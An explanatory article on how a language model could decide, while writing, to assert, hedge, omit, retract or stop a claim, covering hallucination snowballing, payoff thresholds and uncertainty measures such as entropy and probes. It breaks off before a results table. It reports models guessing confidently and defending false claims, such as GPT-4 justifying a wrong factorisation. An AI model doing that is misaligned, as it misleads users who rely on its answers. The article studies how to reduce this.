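# Deciding mid-generation when a language model should stop, hedge or retract a claim

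## How false claims arise partway through a long answer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to write biographies, medical explanations, legal summaries and other answers that run to hundreds of words. Most statements in such an answer may be true while a few are false, and the wording often doesn't show which are which. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Because the model writes the answer in order, a sign of an error can appear before the false words, during them, or several sentences later. The system can then continue the answer, mark the statement as uncertain, leave it out, retract it, or stop. It has to choose based on the text so far, which makes the problem a sequential decision under uncertainty.

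### Writing one token at a time

The model's unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes the question and everything written so far, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple rule then picks one. Under greedy decoding, for instance, the rule takes the most probable token. The new token joins the prefix and the cycle starts again. For a question $q$ and an answer of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

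$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose someone asks for a short life of Marta Lindqvist, an invented botanist, and the model writes this:

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist. She was born in 1912 in Uppsala, entered the university there at eighteen, in 1930, and was thirty-seven when her flora of Gotland appeared in 1949.

Suppose a model writing a biography gives "botanist" a probability of 0.98 as the subject's profession. After "She was born in", it might give 0.30 to 1912, 0.25 to 1921 and the rest to other years and places. Greedy decoding writes 1912, and the year then looks as certain as the profession. The problem began a few tokens earlier, because "She was born" is a very likely way to continue a biography whether or not the model can supply the year. Once those words are in the prefix, the fluent continuations are mostly dates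 and places. The model can still write something vaguer, such as "in the early twentieth century", but an admission of ignorance would have fitted more easily before the sentence started.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for one person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

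The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how common such guessing is. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which allows a model to decline to answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

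That was the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol was at 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded an improvement from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than the GPT-6 Astra it replaced.

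More knowledge does not stop a model from guessing either. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which is roughly right answers minus wrong ones. It therefore gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than half of the 21 it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives between 4 and 5 wrong answers per 100, but gets only 58 right. These are separate factual questions, so the figures do not give an error rate for long answers. They do make it likely that a model which has written "She was born in" will often add a date or place even when it lacks the information.

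### Splitting an answer into claims

A single verdict of "true" or "false" is useless for the Lindqvist biography. Evaluators instead split an answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. Suppose that Lindqvist was in fact born in 1921 and entered the university in 1939. The two sentences then yield nine claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lindqvist was Swedish | true |
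| Lindqvist was a botanist | true |
| She was born in 1912 | false |
| She was born in Uppsala | true |
| She entered the university there at eighteen | true |
| She entered it in 1930 | false |
| She wrote a flora of Gotland | true |
| The flora appeared in 1949 | true |
| She was thirty-seven at the time | false |

A hallucination is a claim stated as fact that is false or, if the model was given a source to work from, unsupported by that source. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which in this example is six of nine, or 67%. Coverage is the share of what is worth saying that the answer gets right. If a reference list holds ten facts about Lindqvist and the six true claims match six of them, coverage is 60%. Deleting the three false claims raises precision to 100% and does not change coverage. Cutting the answer down to "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist"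 also gives 100% precision but lowers coverage to 20%, so scoring answers on precision alone rewards saying very little.

Software can do the splitting and checking. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model extracts the claims and compares each with a Wikipedia page. If a claim fails, the software rewrites it so that it makes sense alone ("She entered it in 1930" becomes "Marta Lindqvist entered Uppsala University in 1930") and checks it against a Google search. On 786 claims from biographies, the verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time. The 11% disagreement matters when two systems' scores differ by only a point or two. Checking one answer also took about seven minutes, which is fine for grading finished answers but far too slow for steering one that is still being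 written.

### How one error leads to others

The model made three false claims about Lindqvist, but only one, the birth year 1912, was a mistake of memory. It derived the other two from that year, dating an event "at eighteen" to 1930 and giving Lindqvist's age as thirty-seven when Lindqvist's flora was published in 1949. The arithmetic is correct, but the model's skill at staying consistent with what it had already written led it to repeat the error.

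Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this pattern hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" before giving any reasoning 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, and Zhang and colleagues argue from complexity theory that this is too little to solve large enough prime and flight problems in one step, unless standard conjectures are false.

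The models defended the answers they had given. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and offered 13 × 745 as proof, yet in a fresh conversation it said that 13 is not a factor. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false supporting claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. This is the paper's most encouraging result for catching errors during writing, because it suggests that a model often has the information it needs to reject a claim it has just written. But the percentages probably overstate how well the models recognize their errors. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the right reply to the checking question is always "no", so a model that simply tended to say "no" would appear to recognize its errors. The models' accuracy on the original questions (40% for ChatGPT, 17% for GPT-4) is a poor guide to ordinary questions for a similar reason,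 since every question within a set had the same right answer.

In biographies, by contrast, an early error had little effect on the precision of later claims. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, then altered a fact in the first sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let the model continue from the falsified opening. The change lowered precision in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, as intended. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. Those later sentences contained about 59 claims on average, so one additional false claim per biography would have lowered precision by 1.7 points. If the false opening caused further errors, either they were few or the model also left out other doubtful details. The altered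 biographies did contain about two fewer claims.

The two findings are consistent because later claims differ in how much they depend on the early one. An explanation of why 9677 is not prime has to contain a false factor, because 9677 is prime. But most claims about an actor's career do not depend on the year of birth, and claims about Lindqvist's flora do not depend on her nationality. An early error snowballs into the claims that depend on it, and an answer may have many of these or hardly any. Snowballing is different from the general tendency of later sentences to contain more unsupported claims. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in several models. Zhao and colleagues trace it mainly to the model running out of facts it holds reliably.

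In longer tasks, more claims can depend on earlier ones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examines systems that search the web and write reports over many steps. It links a later error to an earlier one when the later claim follows from it or an action relies on it. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work. Some of this concentration is expected, because an early error is followed by more text that it can affect. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, and attributes this to how a model conditions on its own output.

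### Measuring doubt and acting on it

Acting during writing requires a number that rises when a claim is likely to be false, and there are several ways to get one. A probe makes a convenient first example. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token, and outputs a probability. The simplest version that Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained computes

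$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ holds the activations at token $i$, training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output is the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. The error may sit in a single token. If the model writes 1912 as "19" and "12", the first half is right for Lindqvist and only the second is wrong, so Obeso and colleagues score a whole phrase by its highest token.

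Recall is the share of false items that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of true items that it flags by mistake. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label training data for their probes, and they tested this labeler by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and had a false positive rate of 15.8% on the details they had left unchanged. Because true details usually far outnumber false ones, mistaken flags can outnumber correct ones even at these rates. If 100 of 1,000 details are false, a detector with these rates would flag about 81 false details and 142 true ones, so nearly two in three flags would be mistaken.

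Recall and the false positive rate both change with the threshold at which a detector raises a flag. AUC, the area under the curve that plots one against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, while a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers reached 0.71.

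AUC measures only how well scores rank claims, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the claims given a 30% chance of being false are false. A system that weighs the harm of stating a false birth year against the loss of omitting a true one needs calibrated probabilities, because it multiplies them by the size of that harm or loss.

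The last term, "stopping time", comes from probability theory and means a rule for when to act that uses only what has been seen so far. "Act at the first token whose score exceeds 0.8" is a stopping time, but "act just before the first false claim" is not, because applying it requires knowing what the model is about to write and whether it is true.

### Where the text can still change

How much stopping, hedging or retracting affects the reader depends on where the doubtful words are. Many current models first write private reasoning, which is not part of the answer and can be long. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a wait of 232 seconds before the first token of the answer. If the model writes 1912 in its reasoning and then changes it to 1921, the reader only waits slightly longer. Reasoning first also keeps the model from committing to a "Yes" or "No" before it has worked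 through the question. When Zhang and colleagues told their models to think step by step, errors on the senator questions vanished and errors on primes fell to 10% or less. But the reasoning is still part of the prefix, so an error in it can lead to further errors. In one flight problem, ChatGPT counted three departures from a city that had two, then listed a nonexistent third flight to match.

A buffered draft is answer text that the software holds back for a sentence, a paragraph or the whole answer before displaying it. The system can delete text from this draft, which the model cannot do by writing more. It can cut the prefix back to "Swedish botanist." and have the model rewrite the next sentence without 1912, and so without the 1930 and the thirty-seven that came from it. The reader waits longer, and the discarded tokens use computing time. The buffer must also hold the false claim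 until a warning arrives, so releasing text one sentence at a time doesn't help if the warning comes in the next sentence.

Many chat products show each token as soon as the model produces it, so the reader sees both the error and the correction. If a biography gives a wrong year, such as 1912, the model usually corrects it by adding a sentence that says the year was wrong. It must also correct the university date and the age, or the biography will contradict itself. Software can erase words from a screen, but a reader who has already copied 1912 into their notes and closed the window will not see the change.

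## Setting the costs of asserting, hedging, omitting and retracting

If a model is unsure of a year it has given, such as 1912, the decision to delete it or make an awkward correction two sentences later depends on how much a false year would hurt the reader and how much the reader would miss a true one. In decision theory, each action has a payoff for every way the facts may turn out, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Any particular set of payoffs is debatable, but once someone has chosen one, the thresholds for acting can be calculated from it.

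### The state, the actions and the score

At each point the system knows the question, the prefix, the doubt scores so far and how much of the text the reader has already seen. Together these form the state. The system does not know which claims are true, although the payoff depends on it. It can do one of five things:

- continue, by stating the next claim plainly ("She was born in 1912");
- hedge, by stating it with a mark of uncertainty ("She was probably born in 1912");
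- omit the claim and go on to the flora;
- retract a claim that is already written, with or without a replacement;
- stop, and end the answer there.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, similarly treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The prefix is the state, each token is an action, and giving up is an extra action with a fixed reward. Their main application is mathematics, where one final answer is right or wrong and the whole reward comes at the end. A biography makes dozens of claims, so its score has to build up claim by claim.

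*LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (Piché, Milios and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this kind for biographies and accounts of historical events. A true claim adds 1, a false one subtracts λ, and declining to answer scores 0. The user picks a target accuracy ρ, and setting λ = ρ/(1 − ρ) gives an answer with exactly that accuracy a score of 0. A target of 80% gives λ = 4, so the Lindqvist biography, with six true claims and three false ones, scores 6 − 12 = −6. Deleting the false claims raises the score to 6. Cutting the answer to "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist" would score only 2, so the score rewards coverage as well as precision.

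Adding up claims is still crude. All three false claims came from one wrong year, so a reader may regard them as a single mistake, but together they add 12 to the total penalty. The sum also gives Lindqvist's nationality the same weight as her life's work. Weighting claims by importance would fix this second problem without changing the method.

### When to assert, hedge or omit

Suppose a plain claim earns 1 if true and loses 4 if false. A hedged claim earns only 0.5 if true, because the reader can do less with it, and loses 1 if false, because the reader had a warning. An omitted claim earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected payoffs are these:

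| Action | Claim true | Claim false | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | +1 | −4 | 5*p* − 4 |
| Hedge | +0.5 | −1 | 1.5*p* − 1 |
| Omit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedging beats omitting when 1.5*p* − 1 > 0, or *p* > 2/3. Asserting beats hedging when 5*p* − 4 > 1.5*p* − 1, or *p* > 6/7 (about 0.86). So the system should omit a claim when *p* is below 2/3, hedge it between 2/3 and 6/7, and assert it above 6/7. If the model's probabilities of 0.98 for "botanist" and 0.30 for 1912 are calibrated, the system should assert the profession, for an expected gain of 0.9, and omit the year, because even a hedged 1912 would lose 0.55 on average.

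Both thresholds are cases of one formula. For any two actions, let *h* be the harm that the more cautious one saves if the claim is false, and *g* the value it gives up if the claim is true. The bolder action is better when

$$p>\frac{h}{h+g}$$

Hedging instead of asserting saves 3 if the claim is false and gives up 0.5 if it is true, so asserting is better only when the probability that the claim is true exceeds 3/3.5 = 6/7. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, derived the two thresholds in general form and applied them to oil exploration, where a company can invest in a field, analyze it further or leave it alone. They calculated thresholds for eight types of oilfield with different costs and revenues. The same 35% chance of oil would lead the company to invest in two of the eight types, analyze three further and leave three alone.

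The formula also shows that a hedge that keeps half the value of a true claim is worth using only if it removes more than half the harm of a false one. If a false hedged claim lost 2.5 instead of 1, hedging would not be the best choice at any probability. The system would assert claims with a probability above 0.8 and omit those below it, just as it would if it could not hedge.

If a model can only assert or omit a claim, an error penalty of *L* gives a confidence threshold of *L*/(1 + *L*) for asserting it. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work, published in 1957 and 1970, on classifiers that may decline to classify. In Chow's setting with two possible labels, a threshold of one-half or less never leads to abstention, because one label is always at least 50% likely. A birth year has many possible values, so even the best guess can be much less than 50% likely.

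In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied, on average, 65% of the time on answers with phrases that strengthen a claim. That is a reason to penalize a false claim more when it is stated confidently than when it is hedged, but it doesn't establish a ratio of four to one. A hedge also has to carry information to reduce harm. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' unprompted hedges barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. At the payoffs in the table, the average hedged answer in that test would lose 0.46 and the average unhedged one about 1. Most of the loss came from the models answering at all, and better wording would have recovered only part of it.

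### Retracting a claim the reader has seen

Once the reader has seen "1912", the model can no longer omit it. Suppose that retracting a true claim gives a total payoff of −0.5, because the reader loses a fact and now distrusts it, and that retracting a false one gives −1, because the correction causes confusion and takes time. These totals replace the +1 and −4 for a claim left standing. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected payoff is 0.5*p* − 1 for retracting it and 5*p* − 4 for leaving it, so retracting is better only when *p* is below 2/3.

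The system should therefore keep a claim it asserted at 0.9 if its confidence falls only slightly. If later evidence lowers the probability to 0.75, leaving the claim alone has an expected payoff of −0.25 and retracting it −0.63. At 0.6, the payoffs are −1 and −0.7, so the system should retract. Between 2/3 and 6/7, it should leave an existing claim in place even though it would not state the claim plainly if it were starting afresh. The thresholds differ because the system could hedge or say nothing without loss to the reader before the claim appeared, whereas retracting it has a negative payoff even when the claim is false.

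The gap also helps keep a system from reversing itself whenever its doubt scores fluctuate. With one threshold at 6/7, it would assert a claim at 0.9, withdraw it at 0.84 and restore it at 0.88. Retraction and omission happen to share the figure 2/3 under these payoffs. If the penalty for retracting a false claim were 2 instead of 1, retraction would be worthwhile only once the claim fell below 4/7. In a buffered draft, deleting a claim only takes up the reader's time, and the original thresholds of 2/3 and 6/7 still apply.

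A small penalty for retraction can also lead a system to publish claims before checking them. Suppose a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, and a perfect check arrives one sentence after it. Asserting the claim and retracting it if the check fails is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 0.05 for a hedge that stays in place. But holding the claim back until the check arrives is worth 0.7, minus any penalty for the delay. If half the readers have left before the correction, the average penalty for a false claim rises from 1 to 2.5, and publishing first is worth −0.05. The departed readers make it riskier to rely on a later retraction, but they don't change the 2/3 threshold, because a retraction doesn't affect them whether the claim was true or false.

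### Why one claim ahead is not far enough

Scoring each claim separately works for asserting, hedging and omitting as long as the choice does not affect what follows, but stopping gives up every later claim. Suppose a system can only continue plainly or stop, and the three remaining claims have probabilities of 0.76, 0.9 and 0.9, with expected scores of −0.2, +0.5 and +0.5. If it considered only the next claim, it would stop, because −0.2 is below the score of 0 for stopping. Continuing through all three has an expected total score of 0.8.

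Working backwards from the last claim gives the correct stopping decision. The last claim is worth 0.5. Continuing from the claim before it is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and continuing from the first is worth −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. These totals are values of the value function, which is the expected final reward of continuing from the present prefix. The optimal stopping rule compares that value with the reward for stopping.

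*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, has an even shorter example. Stopping now gives a reward of 1, stopping one step later gives 0, and stopping after two steps gives 2. The one-step rule stops immediately, for a reward of 1. Looking two steps ahead solves this example but is not always enough. In one of the chapter's estimation problems, a rule that looks one or two observations ahead stops, while a rule that also includes the option of continuing to the 41st observation continues.

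One-step lookahead is optimal in the monotone case, where once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it would still be met at every later step, whatever happened. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) restates this theorem. An answer whose claims became steadily less reliable would fit the monotone case, but real answers often don't. For example, a biography can include a doubtful date and then return to well-documented work.

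The one-step rule can stop too early, but when it recommends continuing, continuing is right, because the system can take the next payoff and then stop. This guarantee is weaker in writing, because some sentences commit the writer to more than one claim. If a system writes "Three things made her flora unusual" and stops after the first, the answer is incomplete. The value of continuing also has to be estimated, because calculating it exactly is infeasible for text. The textbook chapter already calls a problem with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps too large to compute, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

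Much of the difficulty disappears if the system can skip a bad claim. Omitting the claim at 0.76 and stating the other two scores 1, compared with 0.8 for stating all three and 0 for stopping. Hedging that claim instead of omitting it scores 1.14. More generally, if the system can leave out any claim without damaging the rest, no remaining claim has to lower the score, so continuing scores at least as well as stopping. The two tie only when no good claims remain, and then saving the reader's time is a reason to stop.

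The argument fails where claims cannot be skipped one at a time. Deleting a false step from the middle of a proof does not fix the proof, and in the mathematics problems that Davidov and colleagues study, there is only one final answer to save. Stopping also makes sense when the detector shows that the remaining claims are mostly bad but not which ones are good. If each has a probability of 0.6, asserting and hedging both lose on average, and omitting all of them is the same as stopping.

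A system that can search can also gather more evidence before choosing. In *Stop or Clarify?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2027) give a fact-checking system this option and penalize it for each additional search. They point out that doubt alone doesn't justify searching, because some doubtful claims stay doubtful afterwards. With the payoffs above, a perfect check is worth up to 0.6 for a claim with a 0.8 probability of being true, which would otherwise earn 0.2 as a hedge. For a claim with a 0.98 probability, it is worth only 0.08.

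### Who should set the prices

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. No single payoff table can suit both. The following prices are illustrative, with a plain true claim worth 1 and an omission worth 0 in every row:

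| Use | Plain, false | Hedged, true | Hedged, false | Omit below | Assert above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | −4 | +0.5 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Drug dose | −19 | +0.5 | −5 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Brainstorming | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When a user is brainstorming, a suggestion with a one-in-four chance of being right is worth including with a "perhaps", because the user will sift the ideas anyway. The same chance is far too low for a model to suggest a drug dose.

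Higher stakes do not always make omission the better choice, though. For example, a medical answer may contain a warning that two drugs interact dangerously. If omitting a true warning has a cost of 3 instead of 0, and the other costs are the same as for a drug dose, the system should start hedging at a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.91, while the threshold for asserting stays at 0.97. A cautious medical system would then include many more doubtful warnings than doubtful doses, so the costs have to vary with the kind of claim as well as the product.

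Users know most about what is at stake but, as Kalai and colleagues note, seldom specify a confidence threshold. A model's developer can only set defaults, because the model serves too many purposes. According to the same paper, OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concluded that penalties matched to real-world harm were impractical for general evaluations, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a good reason to let whoever builds each application set the penalties. A hospital, for example, can penalize errors about doses differently from errors about background facts. But the builder may also profit from answers that sound complete while patients bear the errors, so the penalties should be open to inspection, and users should at least be able to ask for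 more caution.

Stating the penalties in the prompt is not enough to make a model act on them. Kalai and colleagues told four leading 2025 models the scoring rule, and the models declined more questions as the penalty for an error rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored worse than a system that never answered. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the stated penalty as high as 100 and found almost no change in how often models abstained. Scores improved when the researchers instead applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence, outside the model. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's normalized score rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0. Never answering also scores 0, so the improvement came from avoiding penalties.

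Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the stakes from the effect of the wording in 12 versions of small open models. An instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Within that format, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The newest models may respond better, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow a target in the prompt. For now, it is safer to keep the payoff table in software outside the model. That software still needs good probabilities. When Moon calibrated an outside threshold on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" instruction.

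A deeper objection is that harms of different kinds don't belong on one scale. A wrong birth year embarrasses a student and a wrong dose can kill a patient, and it seems absurd to say how many true sentences would make up for either. The usual reply is that every confidence threshold for answering already implies such a number. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a threshold of 0.85 means that a correct answer gains 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so one mistake cancels between five and six correct answers. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a training reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake sets the threshold at one-half. Even when nobody chose a threshold for a model, its behavior implies one, which *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates as the confidence at which the model is equally likely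 to answer or abstain.

The reply is right that refusing to set penalties doesn't avoid them. But it doesn't show that any given penalty is fair, particularly when one person benefits from the fuller answer and another is harmed by the mistake. It also doesn't justify using one threshold for every claim, which would treat a false dose and a false birth year as equally bad. Still, the penalties can be useful without being precise. Raising the penalty for an unhedged false claim from 4 to 6 moves the threshold for asserting from 0.86 to 0.91, a smaller change than many doubt scores can reliably detect.

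## Choosing a measure of doubt that can be read during writing

Using a payoff table requires an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true, and the estimate has to arrive while the text can still change. The main candidates differ a lot in how much computation and labeling they need. Next-token entropy can be calculated from probabilities the model already produces as it writes. Semantic entropy requires generating about ten extra answers and comparing their meanings. A probe adds almost no computation while the model writes, but someone has to label thousands of answers to train it. All three are indirect measures of whether a claim is true. Next-token entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how widely they are spread across answers with different meanings. A probe measures how closely the model's internal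 state resembles its state during past errors.

### Next-token entropy

At each step the model gives a probability $p(v)$ to every token $v$ that it could write next. The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If "botanist" has 0.98 and two other professions have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.11. If the model gives 0.30 to 1912, 0.25 to 1921 and 0.05 to each of nine other tokens after "She was born in", the entropy is 2.06. Perplexity is a related measure that uses only the token the model wrote. It equals one divided by that token's probability, which is 1.02 for "botanist" and 3.3 for 1912.

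Entropy is the only score in this section that is available before the model picks the token, but it mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. "She was born in" can continue with "Uppsala" or with a year, and both may be true. Entropy is also low when a model writes a wrong date that it has firmly learned. Obeso and colleagues tested entropy on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and found an AUC of 0.84 for one-line trivia answers but only 0.71 for long answers. Part of that drop is probably due to the greater freedom to order and phrase details in a long answer.

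### Where the warning appears in a false phrase

Most false phrases are several tokens long, and entropy is better at detecting the first token than the later ones. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used answers that models had written from supplied source texts. Annotators had marked the unsupported words in those answers. Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities for four older open models (three versions of Llama 2 and one Mistral) and compared the tokens at each position of a false phrase with faithful tokens. Entropy reached an AUC of nearly 0.8 on the first false token, but was barely above chance (0.5) on later ones.

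This happens because the model conditions each token on the prefix, which also makes errors snowball. Suppose a model invents a teacher for Lindqvist named Henrik Madsen. It makes the invention at the first token, "Hen", when it has many names to choose from. Once "Hen" is in the prefix, "rik" is almost certain because it only completes the spelling.

The median false phrase in these data had six to eight tokens, so averaging entropy over a phrase mixes one informative value with five or more that carry almost no information. Taking the highest value instead keeps the informative one. Using only the first token would be riskier, because an annotator's phrase may begin before the error does, as with the correct "19" in "1912". Snel and Oh also found that first-token detection varied heavily between individual answers, and that none of the probability-based scores they tried worked at every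 position.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the doubt about wording by comparing meanings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the usual procedure. The system samples several answers to the same question, typically ten, with enough randomness for them to differ. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "She was born in 1912" and "Her birth year was 1912" belong together. "She was born in the 1910s" does not join them, because it doesn't imply 1912. The final step computes the entropy over the groups, where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$:

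$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Suppose that of ten answers about Lindqvist's birth, three give 1912, three give 1921, two give 1908, one gives 1915 and one gives 1918. The semantic entropy is

$$-(2\times 0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2+2\times 0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 1.50$$

If nine of ten answers about her profession say "botanist" in various ways and one says "zoologist", the entropy is 0.33. If the system had treated each different wording as a separate answer, both questions could have had the same entropy of ln 10, or 2.30.

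The grouping helps more on some questions than on others. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84 on five sets of short questions. Predictive entropy, which skips the grouping, came within about three points of it on four sets but was 16 points lower on the fifth, which had biomedical questions. Grouping can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because if all ten answers give 1912, the semantic entropy is zero even when that year is wrong.

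Long answers are harder because there is no single question to ask again. *SeSE* (2025) describes the standard workaround, which is to split the text into claims, write several questions that each claim would answer, ask the model those questions afresh, and average the semantic entropy over the questions. With three questions per claim and ten answers per question, the nine claims about Lindqvist would take 270 extra answers. This process cannot start until the claim is complete. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, also question the model about its claims, and combine agreement between samples with a check on each sample's faithfulness.

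Obeso and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation. They cut the text just before a name or date, sampled ten short continuations, and had GPT-4.1 judge which ones meant the same. On long answers from Llama 3.3, this reached an AUC of 0.71, the same as plain token entropy, which needs far less computation still. This is probably because continuations can differ in meaning without any of them being false. If five samples continued "She was born in" with "Uppsala" and five with "1921", they would form two groups and give an entropy of 0.69, although both details are true. The method also requires the starting position of each name or date, which the researchers took from their annotations but a live system would have to guess.

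Kossen and colleagues avoid the sampling by training a probe to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low from the activations of a single answer. This needs no human or web-based labels, because the training targets come from the model's own samples. The probes worked even on activations from just before the first word of an answer. They also transferred to new question sets better than probes trained on correctness, but they didn't match full semantic entropy. A score of this kind can warn that a question is risky before the model writes anything false, but it can't identify which detail of the answer, such as a date, is wrong.

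### Training a probe to find false details

To learn to locate errors, a probe needs training text with each false detail labeled. Obeso and colleagues collected answers to LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts asking for long factual answers, and to a set ten times larger that added biographies, legal cases and requests for citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out names, dates, numbers and references in each answer and labeled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers discarded any phrase it picked out that did not appear word for word in the answer. They counted both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinations, so the training data treated a true but obscure detail as false if the search failed to confirm it.

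The linear probe reads the activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. A stronger version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the earlier layers by a method known as LoRA. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\omega)\sum_{i}w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Big)$$

$p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty of $-\ln p$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is 0. The first sum applies this penalty to every token and gives tokens inside a labeled phrase ten times the weight of the others. The second sum uses only the highest score in each phrase $s$.

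Suppose the probe gives "19" a score of 0.1 and "12" a score of 0.9, and the label for the whole year is "false". The token-level penalty before weighting is 2.30 for "19" plus 0.11 for "12", which would push the probe to raise its score for "19" even though "19" is correct. The phrase term is only 0.11, because a false phrase needs just one high-scoring token. If the year had been true, the phrase term would have been 2.30 for the same scores, because every token in a true phrase has to score low. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe goes from getting feedback on every token to concentrating on the most informative ones.

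These are the results for Llama 3.3. The recall column gives the share of false details caught when the threshold lets through 10% of true ones as false alarms:

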